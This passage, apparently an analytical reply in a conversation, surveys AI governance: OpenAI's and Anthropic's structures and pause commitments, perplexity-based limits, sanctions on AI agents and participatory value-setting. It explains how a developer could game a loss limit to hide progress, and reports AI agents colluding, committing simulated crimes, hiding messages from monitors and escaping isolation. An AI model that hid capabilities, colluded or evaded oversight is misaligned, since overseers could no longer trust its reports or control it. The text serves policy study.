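That is a good reply, but much of the table would fit any large company. Oil companies also lobby and keep secrets. The last two rows are more informative, because OpenAI's founders had tried to build a company that others could correct.

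### Who can overrule the company?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, so that it would not have to earn a return for anyone. In 2019 it created a business that could take investors' money. The non-profit's board controlled this business. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would receive anything beyond that.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left the board.

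Casper called this incorrigibility, the alignment term for resisting correction. He is right about the outcome, but the employees' threat was lawful, and they may sincerely have thought the board was wrong. Many also owned shares whose value depended on what happened. The board could legally dismiss the chief executive, but the company was worth little without its staff, who could work elsewhere.

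OpenAI replaced this structure in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and it removed the limits on investors' returns. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the plan go ahead under certain conditions, including that directors consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and that a committee of the foundation can halt a release.

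The restructuring gave investors more to gain from rapid growth, but it may also have made OpenAI's safety promises harder to break, because the company made them to officials who can take it to court. The promises still depend on directors who are willing to confront the company. The 2023 board did so by firing Sam Altman, but he returned as CEO within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

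Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also a public benefit corporation. It set up a trust whose trustees own no shares in the company and would gradually gain the right to elect most of its directors. But the original design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The law adds little protection for the members of the public whom the company's purpose is meant to protect. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough.

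### A promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also committed to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful developers carried on.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller defence of the company's strategy that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei thinks this works best if Anthropic leads, but admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. He considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable,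 because AI has great benefits, authoritarian states might build it first, and he believes it can be made safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be made safe.

Critics see this as an excuse. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. More specifically, the center accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as an advantage, abandoning its unilateral promise to pause and lobbying to weaken safety bills, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. The sale raised more than $81 billion and valued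 the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Casper signed, although in 2024 he thought Anthropic took safety much more seriously than its rivals. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who compared AI rewards with incomplete contracts, also signed, as did Oliver Hart, who shared a Nobel prize with Holmström for work on contracts. But the signatories also include people who want AI built as fast as possible, so the group is unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

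The critics are right that the February decision matters. A promise to pause is only useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when AI was advancing quickly and competition was intense. This does not prove that its leaders were insincere. A driver who wants everyone to stop buying leaded petrol may still buy it while everyone else does. If Anthropic's leaders are in a similar position, their company is a good example of institutional misalignment. If they would want to build AI this fast even without competitors, the critics disagree with their judgment.

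In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing against its own interests. He also points out that a company leading the Race to the Top draws its rivals into the race to superintelligence. He thinks Anthropic's precautions are inadequate, and that getting rivals to copy them does little to make up for this.

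OpenAI provides similar evidence. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep expanding responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, three days earlier, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Pachocki did not say that labs already needed to slow down, so he wasn't contradicting his employer. But it is unusual for a company's most senior researcher to give such a warning about the whole industry.

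### Six weeks

Both companies have since slowed down a little. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

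In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Lifland and Amodei could both be right. A company that postpones a training run for six weeks may lose part of its lead but hardly slow the technology, because its other research continues in the meantime.

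Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's experiments, waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better models. If developers did this throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The effects add up because the wait applies to every new model. These estimates come from a forecasting model, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

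On the same day, OpenAI's leaders announced that they had paused the training and evaluation of their best models in September, at a "real competitive cost". They named no outsider who could confirm the pause, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Anthropic's and OpenAI's pauses show that a company can sometimes act against its short-term interest, but not that it will do so when it has more to lose.

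### A yardstick for slowing down

To slow down together, companies need to agree on what to measure. Pachocki proposed perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a word in a large amount of text. If it gives the correct fragment a probability *p*, its loss on that fragment is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so lower perplexity means better predictions.

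OpenAI measures its models' loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had an average loss of about 0.99, which is a perplexity of 2.7, as if the model were choosing at random among 2.7 fragments each time. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

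Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. This would turn perplexity from a research tool into a proxy for danger with large sums of money at stake, the situation Goodhart's law describes.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) why loss would make a poor limit by itself. One reason is that a developer could easily game it by making its model look worse, whereas a Wells Fargo banker had to make a number look better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any fragment containing a Z, so its perplexity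 would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

A less obvious version would also work. Suppose a company should stop if its model's loss falls below 0.70, and its new model scores 0.68. The company retrains the model to assign a one-in-a-billion probability to certain rare fragments, which make up one in every 500 fragments in the test. The loss on each of these rises to about 20.7, which raises the average loss by 0.04 to 0.72. The model now appears to be within the limit, and the change has hidden almost two years of progress at the pace of 2022 to 2025.

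The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives his figures for four of OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's own index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
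| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also fears that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning exercises contributed to recent incidents. Holmström and Milgrom's teacher had a similar choice between measured and unmeasured work, but a bonus would draw the teacher's effort towards the measured work, whereas a limit on loss would push companies' effort away from reducing loss.

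This was foreseeable, since *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining might miss other routes to more capable AI. Pachocki had acknowledged the same gap and the difficulty of comparing companies that test their models on different text.

An imperfect limit could still help. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that reasoning models whose weights anyone can download improved over time even at the same perplexity, about 52 per cent as fast as the best such models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, which is far more than a six-week delay would achieve. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies under a limit would try harder to improve their models in other ways. Larsen and colleagues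 support a limit as a first version that people could keep amending, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, but Pachocki had not named a third party.

Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These measures would be harder to game than loss alone, but companies would still be evaluating themselves unless someone else did it.

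### From company decisions to a model's behaviour

A company's priorities affect more than its release dates. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, trace how they enter the models themselves. An institutional logic is a set of shared assumptions about what counts as success and who has the authority to decide. A market rewards profit, for instance, while a profession respects expertise. Sarkar and Faik list points at which such assumptions can influence a model:

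| Stage | What goes in | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Ratings and examples of good answers | Who rates the answers, by what guidelines, and what happens when raters disagree |
| Principles and tests | Written principles, rules for refusing requests, benchmarks | Which legal and ethical ideas to use, and what counts as passing |
| Oversight | Definitions of harm, feedback from people affected | Which harms come first, and whose views count |

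Suppose a company is training an AI homework tutor. If it pays pupils to pick the answer they like best, the tutor will probably learn to give them the solution. If it pays teachers to pick the answer that would teach the pupil most, the tutor may learn to give a hint. Both groups can do their job perfectly, and the difference comes from the company's decision, before training began, about whom to ask and what to ask them.

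Companies often claim to follow more than one logic, such as profit and safety. Sarkar and Faik call the combination "hybrid" if both logics guide decisions, and "hijacked" if the company uses the language of one while deciding by the other. To tell the two cases apart, they ask whether the second logic lasts, whether it shapes the company's core work, and whether the company has a credible way to settle conflicts between the two logics.

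Sarkar and Faik's only example is hypothetical. A university buys an AI tutor and publicly describes it as an addition to human tutors, while citing savings on graduate students' labour in its internal plans. They class this as a hybrid of professional and market logic, partly because the university has a long contract with the supplier. That seems too generous, because a long contract shows that the commercial relationship will last, but not that concern for good teaching will.

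The questions in this test are more useful than this answer. Anthropic gives safety some role in its core work, since it delayed a training run and has let independent evaluators work inside the company. But its promise to pause did not last, and its own leaders usually decide when safety conflicts with competition. By this test, the company is neither clearly hybrid nor clearly hijacked.

### What outsiders can do

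Outside auditors can check things that the public has to take on trust. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to check whether a company is gaming perplexity. The auditors would read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal abilities the company has hidden. Amodei wants the law to require "embedded evaluators", who would work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily, but a company can end a voluntary arrangement. Even if evaluators had a legal right to stay, they would have no power to stop a danger they reported.

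Whistleblowers can reveal problems that auditors didn't think to ask about. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped this policy after journalists exposed it. A 2025 California law protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Such protection would help most when a problem is secret, as at Wells Fargo, and less when it is already public, as it was when Pachocki published his warning.

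Liability makes a company pay for some of the harm it does to others. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want AI companies to stay liable for carelessness even when they have complied with safety laws, but neither thinks liability is enough. In the earlier example, a developer that had to pay the full $6 billion for a failure would not release its model at a 10 per cent risk. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

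For the worst risks, someone therefore has to be able to stop a developer in advance. Guest and colleagues suggest licences, which would let a regulator block a release whose risks are worth taking for the developer but not for society. Amodei also thinks governments should be able to block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally. Lifland expects such decisions to be contentious because the science of measuring risk is so poor, but he still prefers this approach to trusting the companies.

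Law can also slow all the competitors at once, which no single company's promise can do. A company that must wait 90 days loses much less if its rivals must wait too. But companies will try to influence the rules, as Anthropic's critics accuse it of doing, and one country's law does not bind developers in another. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei also wants to cooperate with China on safety, but he would keep building in the meantime.

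## Can rules and sanctions designed for people keep AI agents in line?

Fines, licences and liability can restrain the companies that build AI. Some researchers want to use similar tools on AI agents themselves. They assume that institutions change the consequences of people's behaviour without changing what people want, as when property rights discourage theft without removing the desire to steal. If so, rules might also restrain an AI whose goals nobody has managed to align.

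Sanctions are only part of what keeps people in line. Most drivers, for example, slow down near a school even when there is no camera. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) accept that human institutions also draw on moral commitment, emotion and concern for reputation. AI systems may have no reliable equivalent, so they want rules for AI to depend entirely on explicit penalties.

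### Rules with an "or else"

The framework's main parts are public rules, a monitor that looks for breaches, a controller that imposes the consequences, and a permanent log. The monitor judges agents only by what they do. An agent that breaks a rule might first get a warning, then a fine, then a suspension, and could return to good standing by behaving well. Anyone can read in advance which behaviour leads to which consequence.

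Pierucci and colleagues distinguish norms, which set out what agents must do, from rules, which also set a penalty for not doing it. On their account, training and written instructions give an AI only norms, which it may ignore when breaking them helps it reach a goal. A penalty should remove the temptation if its size times the chance of receiving it is at least as large as the gain. If an agent gains £100 from each breach and the monitor catches one breach in four, the penalty has to be at least £400.

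They also argue that checking one set of rules is easier than checking many agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might behave badly together, and 100 agents form 4,950, but the same rules can cover every pair. However, rules that deter ten agents may not deter 100, because a larger group can find more loopholes.

### Two firms and two products

In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the framework in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price.

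Suppose two firms can each make bricks and tiles at £40 a pallet. The price of each product starts at £100 and falls by £1 for every pallet of it the firms make. If they compete in both products, each firm makes 20 pallets of bricks and 20 of tiles, the price is £60, and each earns £800. If one firm takes bricks and the other takes tiles, each makes 30 pallets, the price rises to £70, and each earns £900. Together the firms gain £200, but buyers lose £700, because they pay £10 more for each of 60 pallets and go without 20 more they would have bought at £60.

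Human firms have often colluded. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices, as Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) recount in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. AI agents can divide a market without discussing it, since each can see what the other produces.

In the experiment, language models ran both firms. Three markets paired a model with itself (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and three paired different models. Each agent had instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit. It could see past prices and quantities and keep notes, but it could not send messages to its rival. There were 90 runs under each of three conditions:

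- no rules;
- a written ban on collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, with a warning that someone might be monitoring the firms, but no penalties;
- enforced rules, under which software looked for signs of collusion and issued warnings, fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and suspensions.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The score depends on how much each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with what competition would produce. The comparison matters because a firm that can make one product more cheaply will specialise to some extent even without colluding.

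| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforced rules lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written ban had little effect, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

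This effect is large, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the penalties. Under the enforced rules, each firm also received a notice every round with its status and an instruction to "diversify across commodities", which is almost exactly what the score measures. Sending the same notices without fines would have helped separate the effect of punishment from that of clear, repeated instructions.

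The monitor also checked for much the same things that the score measured. Two firms could satisfy both by each making some of every product while keeping total output low, and buyers would still overpay. The main results do not include the prices buyers paid, and the fall in profits may partly reflect the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds. The threat of punishment did not stop every breach, since the software issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

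### Two proposals without a test

*Alignment as Institutional Design* applies economic ideas to the parts of a single AI system. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because trading in a market has costs. Similarly, an AI would waste effort if every small part of it competed for computing power. The paper therefore proposes five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation. Each module's share of computing power depends on its performance. This share works like a property right and makes it easier to see which module is wasting resources or damaging the others' work.

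Suppose the system makes up a plausible answer because that takes little effort. The knowledge module detects a conflict with its stored facts, and the modules responsible lose resources. Over time, modules lose more resources by making things up than they would use to work out the truth. People would still choose the modules, set the initial penalties and watch for drift.

This depends on a module detecting the falsehood. If the knowledge module lacks the fact, making something up is still the easiest option. The paper warns that the modules might settle on bland answers that avoid penalties and help nobody. It reports no experiment, and developers do not generally build today's leading language models from such modules.

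*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work to firms that use AI. Ostrom studied how communities share resources such as fisheries without exhausting them, and found eight principles behind arrangements that last. They include clear boundaries, monitoring, a say for the people affected, and penalties that increase with the offence. Lobster fishers in Maine, for example, defend informal territories. An intruder may first get a verbal warning, then find his traps tampered with or destroyed, and eventually lose access to the area.

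In Harré's version for AI, the people affected would help set the rules, and sanctions for breaking them would range from a mild correction to shutting the system down. He argues that Amazon's automated scheduling failed partly because workers had no say in it. The software gave some of them shifts less than eight hours apart, which company policy technically allowed. Absences and safety incidents increased, workers protested, and the company eventually abandoned the system.

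He also shows mathematically how rising penalties can change behaviour. Two prisoners each get one year if both stay silent and two years if both betray each other. If only one betrays, he goes free and the other gets three years. Betrayal therefore shortens a prisoner's sentence by one year whatever the other does. Suppose each betrayal also adds half a year for every earlier betrayal on his record. Once he has three, betraying again adds a year and a half, so he does better to stay silent.

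These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, because Harré did not compare them with institutions that followed Ostrom's principles and failed. He also recognises that monitoring and enforcement cost money, and expects firms to keep a set of rules only if it is worth the expense. The lobster fishers also have the advantage that they know one another and will be back in the same harbour next year.

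### Something to lose

The agents in the Cournot market had instructions to maximise profit, so a fine had an obvious effect on them. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tried sanctions on agents with more varied aims. They simulated a town of ten agents, all running on the same Grok model. The agents could work, talk and vote, but they could also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. In one study, victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere, and the offender lost influence in the town if the report was proven.

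An agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict.

That suggests the penalty took away something Anchor did not much care about. But the penalty was also too small to outweigh the gain from crime. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence and a proven report took away 210, but agents reported only about a third of crimes. Even if every report had led to a sanction, the expected loss would have been about 69 points per crime. The experiment therefore does not show that Anchor would have kept committing crimes if the expected loss had exceeded the gain.

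The other nine agents may have responded to more certain punishment. They committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when it came from a signed record of every action. There were only five runs of each version, and the agents with the signed record were also told that a reported crime was always proven.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that most AI systems in use have no lasting interest in their own future that a penalty could threaten. Developers could try to give them one, but a system that wanted to keep its position might resist shutdown or hide its faults. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers a similar objection by pointing out that an agent need not feel fear or pain for a penalty to work, because it already acts in ways that tend to bring about particular results. This is a good answer when the penalty interferes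 with those results, but whoever sets the penalty must then know roughly what the agent is pursuing. Pierucci and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that sanctions can work whatever an agent's goals are.

Sanctions can still be useful against an agent that does not respond to them. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) treats them partly as containment, since limiting how fast an agent can act reduces the damage it does, and partly as a signal to its operator. The operator usually has something to lose. But Hadfield and Koh note that the law seldom holds people liable for harm they could not have foreseen, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may foresee very little of what it does. One alternative they discuss is making agents legal persons with their own assets, which a court could seize.

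### Copies and new names

Penalties that rise with each offence work only if the record stays with the offender. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could change 1 per cent of a punished model and release it under a new name. In Harré's example, the model's record would then return to zero, and it would again gain from betrayal.

Identity is partly a legal invention for people too. Hadfield and Koh describe how China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames to make taxation easier, and think AI agents will need a registration system. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses permanently recording which agent created which, so that a new agent inherits its creator's reputation. This would make a new name less useful for escaping a bad reputation, but only if other agents and businesses refused to deal with agents without a record.

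Copies also make it hard to decide whom to punish. If one of 1,000 identical agents breaks a rule, suspending it leaves 999 that might do the same. Suspending them all would cut off many customers whose agents had done nothing wrong.

### Breaches that nobody sees

The monitor in the Cournot market could see every price and quantity. But outside a simulation, language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and Idowu and colleagues warn that it may be nearly impossible to prove whether agents meant to coordinate or independently found the same profitable strategy. If regulators punish every suspicious pattern, agents may also give up useful cooperation.

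Competition authorities deal with secrecy partly by rewarding the first company to confess. MAN, one of the truck makers, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest offering AI agents a similar deal. This might work between rivals, but probably less well between copies of one model that share a goal. Informing can also put an agent at risk. In the town where agents could report from anywhere, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

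The problem gets worse when an AI outperforms its overseers. If they catch only one breach in 1,000, it takes a penalty of £100,000 to deter a breach that gains the agent £100, and the agent may not have that much to lose.

### Who enforces the rules?

Even a visible breach may go unpunished. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes an AI that cares only about making paperclips and can either buy zinc or steal it. If people can punish theft severely enough and would do so, the AI buys the zinc, although it gives no weight to human welfare. But if a theft costs people £10 million and punishing it costs them £30 million, the threat of punishment is not credible and the AI steals the zinc.

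The model assumes an AI too weak to escape punishment. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) considers one that can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy. Economic sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might have little effect on such an AI. Pierucci and colleagues' framework does not solve this problem, because its controller can only deter agents it can punish.

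The enforcer also has to be honest. In another study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which ran the town's software. When that organisation was honest, the software refused every attempted crime. When the researchers made the organisation cheat, its agents committed 71 crimes. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and all 55 of its own false accusations against other organisations' agents. Robodebt's victims faced a similar problem because the department enforcing the rules was breaking them.

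The cheating achieved nothing when every organisation checked a shared record for itself. This result followed largely from how Hyland-Wood and colleagues built the system, and two of the three researchers had designed the protocol they were testing. The agents also had no means of attacking the protocol, so the study provides little evidence about an AI stronger than its enforcer.

Unlike punishment, blocking harmful actions in advance works even on an agent with nothing to lose. In the town's first two studies, no crimes occurred in any of the eight runs where the software blocked them all. But blocking covers only the actions someone has thought to list. When the software allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their allowance of intimidation and started punching instead. A capable AI may also get past the barrier, as OpenAI's agents did when they got around their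 isolation and attacked Hugging Face.

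## Which proposals would reform institutions and align AI together?

Penalties like those in *Institutional AI* don't change an agent's goals, and they depend on an honest enforcer. Other researchers want to change both AI systems' goals and what institutions reward. Edelman and colleagues' full-stack alignment is the most detailed proposal. The "stack" runs from a person using an app, through the AI system and the company that owns it, to markets and governments. Full-stack alignment would use the same description of people's values at every level, whereas reverse alignment concentrates on the institutions.

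### From friendship to revenue

In the proposal's main example, someone joins a social network because she wants meaningful connection with other people. The software that chooses which posts she sees can't observe this wish, so it measures her engagement. The company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. None of these figures shows whether she feels closer to anyone.

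Suppose the network earns 1p from advertisers for each minute she spends on it. On Monday it suggests she ring an old friend, and she spends ten minutes on the app and an hour on the phone. On Tuesday it shows her videos for 70 minutes. She counts as one active user on both days, but the company earns 10p on Monday and 70p on Tuesday, so software trained to raise revenue will learn to show her videos.

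Joe Edelman, the lead author, has worked on this problem for years. He coined the phrase "time well spent" as a measure for online services, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*. He and his co-authors also blame how slowly problems are corrected, since laws can take years or decades to respond while technology keeps changing.

A better record of what people value would help a company that doesn't know what its users want, but it would do much less about a company that knows and earns more by ignoring them. Wells Fargo's leaders kept their sales targets despite years of warnings, so they needed a different incentive more than better information.

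### The trouble with preferences and plain text

Economists usually represent what people want as preferences, which rank the available options. AI developers do something similar when they train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Edelman and colleagues object that a ranking records what someone chose but not why. A woman who puts her career before her friends produces the same data whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Economists can exclude choices caused by addiction or poor information, but they then need some other standard for what counts as either.

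Rankings also make moral disagreements look like differences in taste. One group may want to protect free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants to limit harmful speech because it threatens safety. The groups can discuss these reasons and perhaps agree on a rule. A system that records only that they rank two policies in opposite orders can't help them do this, because it doesn't have their reasons.

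The other common method is to write values down in ordinary language. In constitutional AI, a model learns to judge its own answers by a list of principles called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the choices of paid raters. But Edelman and colleagues think plain text is too vague. If a developer tells a model to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, the model could reasonably give them, refuse, or explain only the ideas. If the developer adds "but be safe" after a mishap, the model may refuse all medical questions.

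Plain text also allows slogans. Someone who contributes "Abolish the Police" may have a considered view about community safety or may just be showing which side they are on. Edelman and colleagues don't extend this criticism to law, because courts have precedents and procedures for interpreting vague words.

### A constitution from the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether the public could write a model's principles. Researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They left out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Pol.is to write 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, which left 275.

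To choose among these, software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. It then gave each statement a score for group-aware consensus:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. If 95 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B support a statement, it has 77 per cent support overall but scores only 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40). A statement that 72 per cent of each group supports scores 0.52 (0.72 × 0.72), so it ranks higher even though it has fewer supporters.

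*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes this process as "a kind of rule by the majority", which is only partly right. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included, which means 85 per cent support in each of the two groups if both support it equally. But a small minority spread across the two groups could still lose every vote.

Huang and colleagues turned the winning statements into a constitution, with instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of its concepts also appeared in the constitution Anthropic had written for its own models. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

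| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The fall in bias is the clearest benefit. The harmlessness result is confusing because the study calls the rating "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, which would reverse its meaning. Either way the difference is small, since the ratings work like those in chess, where a 22-point lead means winning about 53 per cent of the time.

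When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained why scientists think it was real, and the other model refused to answer. But on political questions, the model with the public constitution more often declined to give an opinion. As a result, its answers matched the views of every political group less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The participants seem to have wanted an impartial chatbot more than one that shared their opinions.

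Huang and colleagues did not directly test whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely such models follow a particular principle. The study also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict.

Participants could also influence only how the chatbot answered, not when Anthropic released a model or whom it sold to. The researchers removed the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing a constitution would not enable a model to do that.

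### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues want to replace both rankings and plain text with what they call thick models of value. These are structured descriptions that limit what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold, much as grammar limits how people build sentences but not what they say. The limits can take several forms:

- **Format:** a value has to be part of living well, which excludes money that someone wants only as a means to something else.
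- **Practice:** a norm has to be one that a community really accepts or uses to cooperate.
- **Fitness:** a value has to hold up from many people's points of view, as honesty tends to.
- **Improvement:** a new value has to correct a fault in an old one or reconcile two that conflict. Someone torn between honesty and tact might settle on respect for the person they are talking to.

Edelman and colleagues suggest five areas where such models could be useful.

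| Area | Possible failure | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Personal assistants | An engaging assistant makes a vulnerable user dependent on it | Ask what the user cares about: "healthy living" may mean enjoying exercise, not better test results |
| Social norms | An AI moderator bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur | Consider what the rule is for and whether the people it affects could accept it |
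| Negotiation | AI agents turn a small trade dispute into sanctions and cyberattacks | Let agents make commitments based on values, and check that they are sincere |
| The economy | AI companions displace human company | Pay suppliers for the benefit they bring to people |
| Democratic regulation | A company's AI gets permits for a project that displaces many people before they can respond | Use AI representatives that know what citizens value and can negotiate immediately |

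They admit that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations. For the last area, they ask how AI representatives could stay democratically legitimate when they act too fast for people to oversee them, but don't have an answer. Officials who act for citizens before those citizens can object are part of the problem the proposal is meant to solve.

### Building a moral graph

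The most developed thick model comes from Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* All three also worked on full-stack alignment. Their method, moral graph elicitation, collects people's values and records which ones they consider wiser in a given situation. It works as follows:

1. A participant chooses a hard question that someone might ask a chatbot. The study offered a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and a request to describe the weapons that rioters used on 6 January 2021.
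2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks the participant what an AI should consider when it answers. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about a choice they have made or a person they admire, and what mattered in that case.
3. The chatbot summarises the answers on a "values card", which lists what someone with this value pays attention to. The participant can edit the card. Software later merges cards that express the same value.
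4. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three and judges whether the person in the story became wiser.
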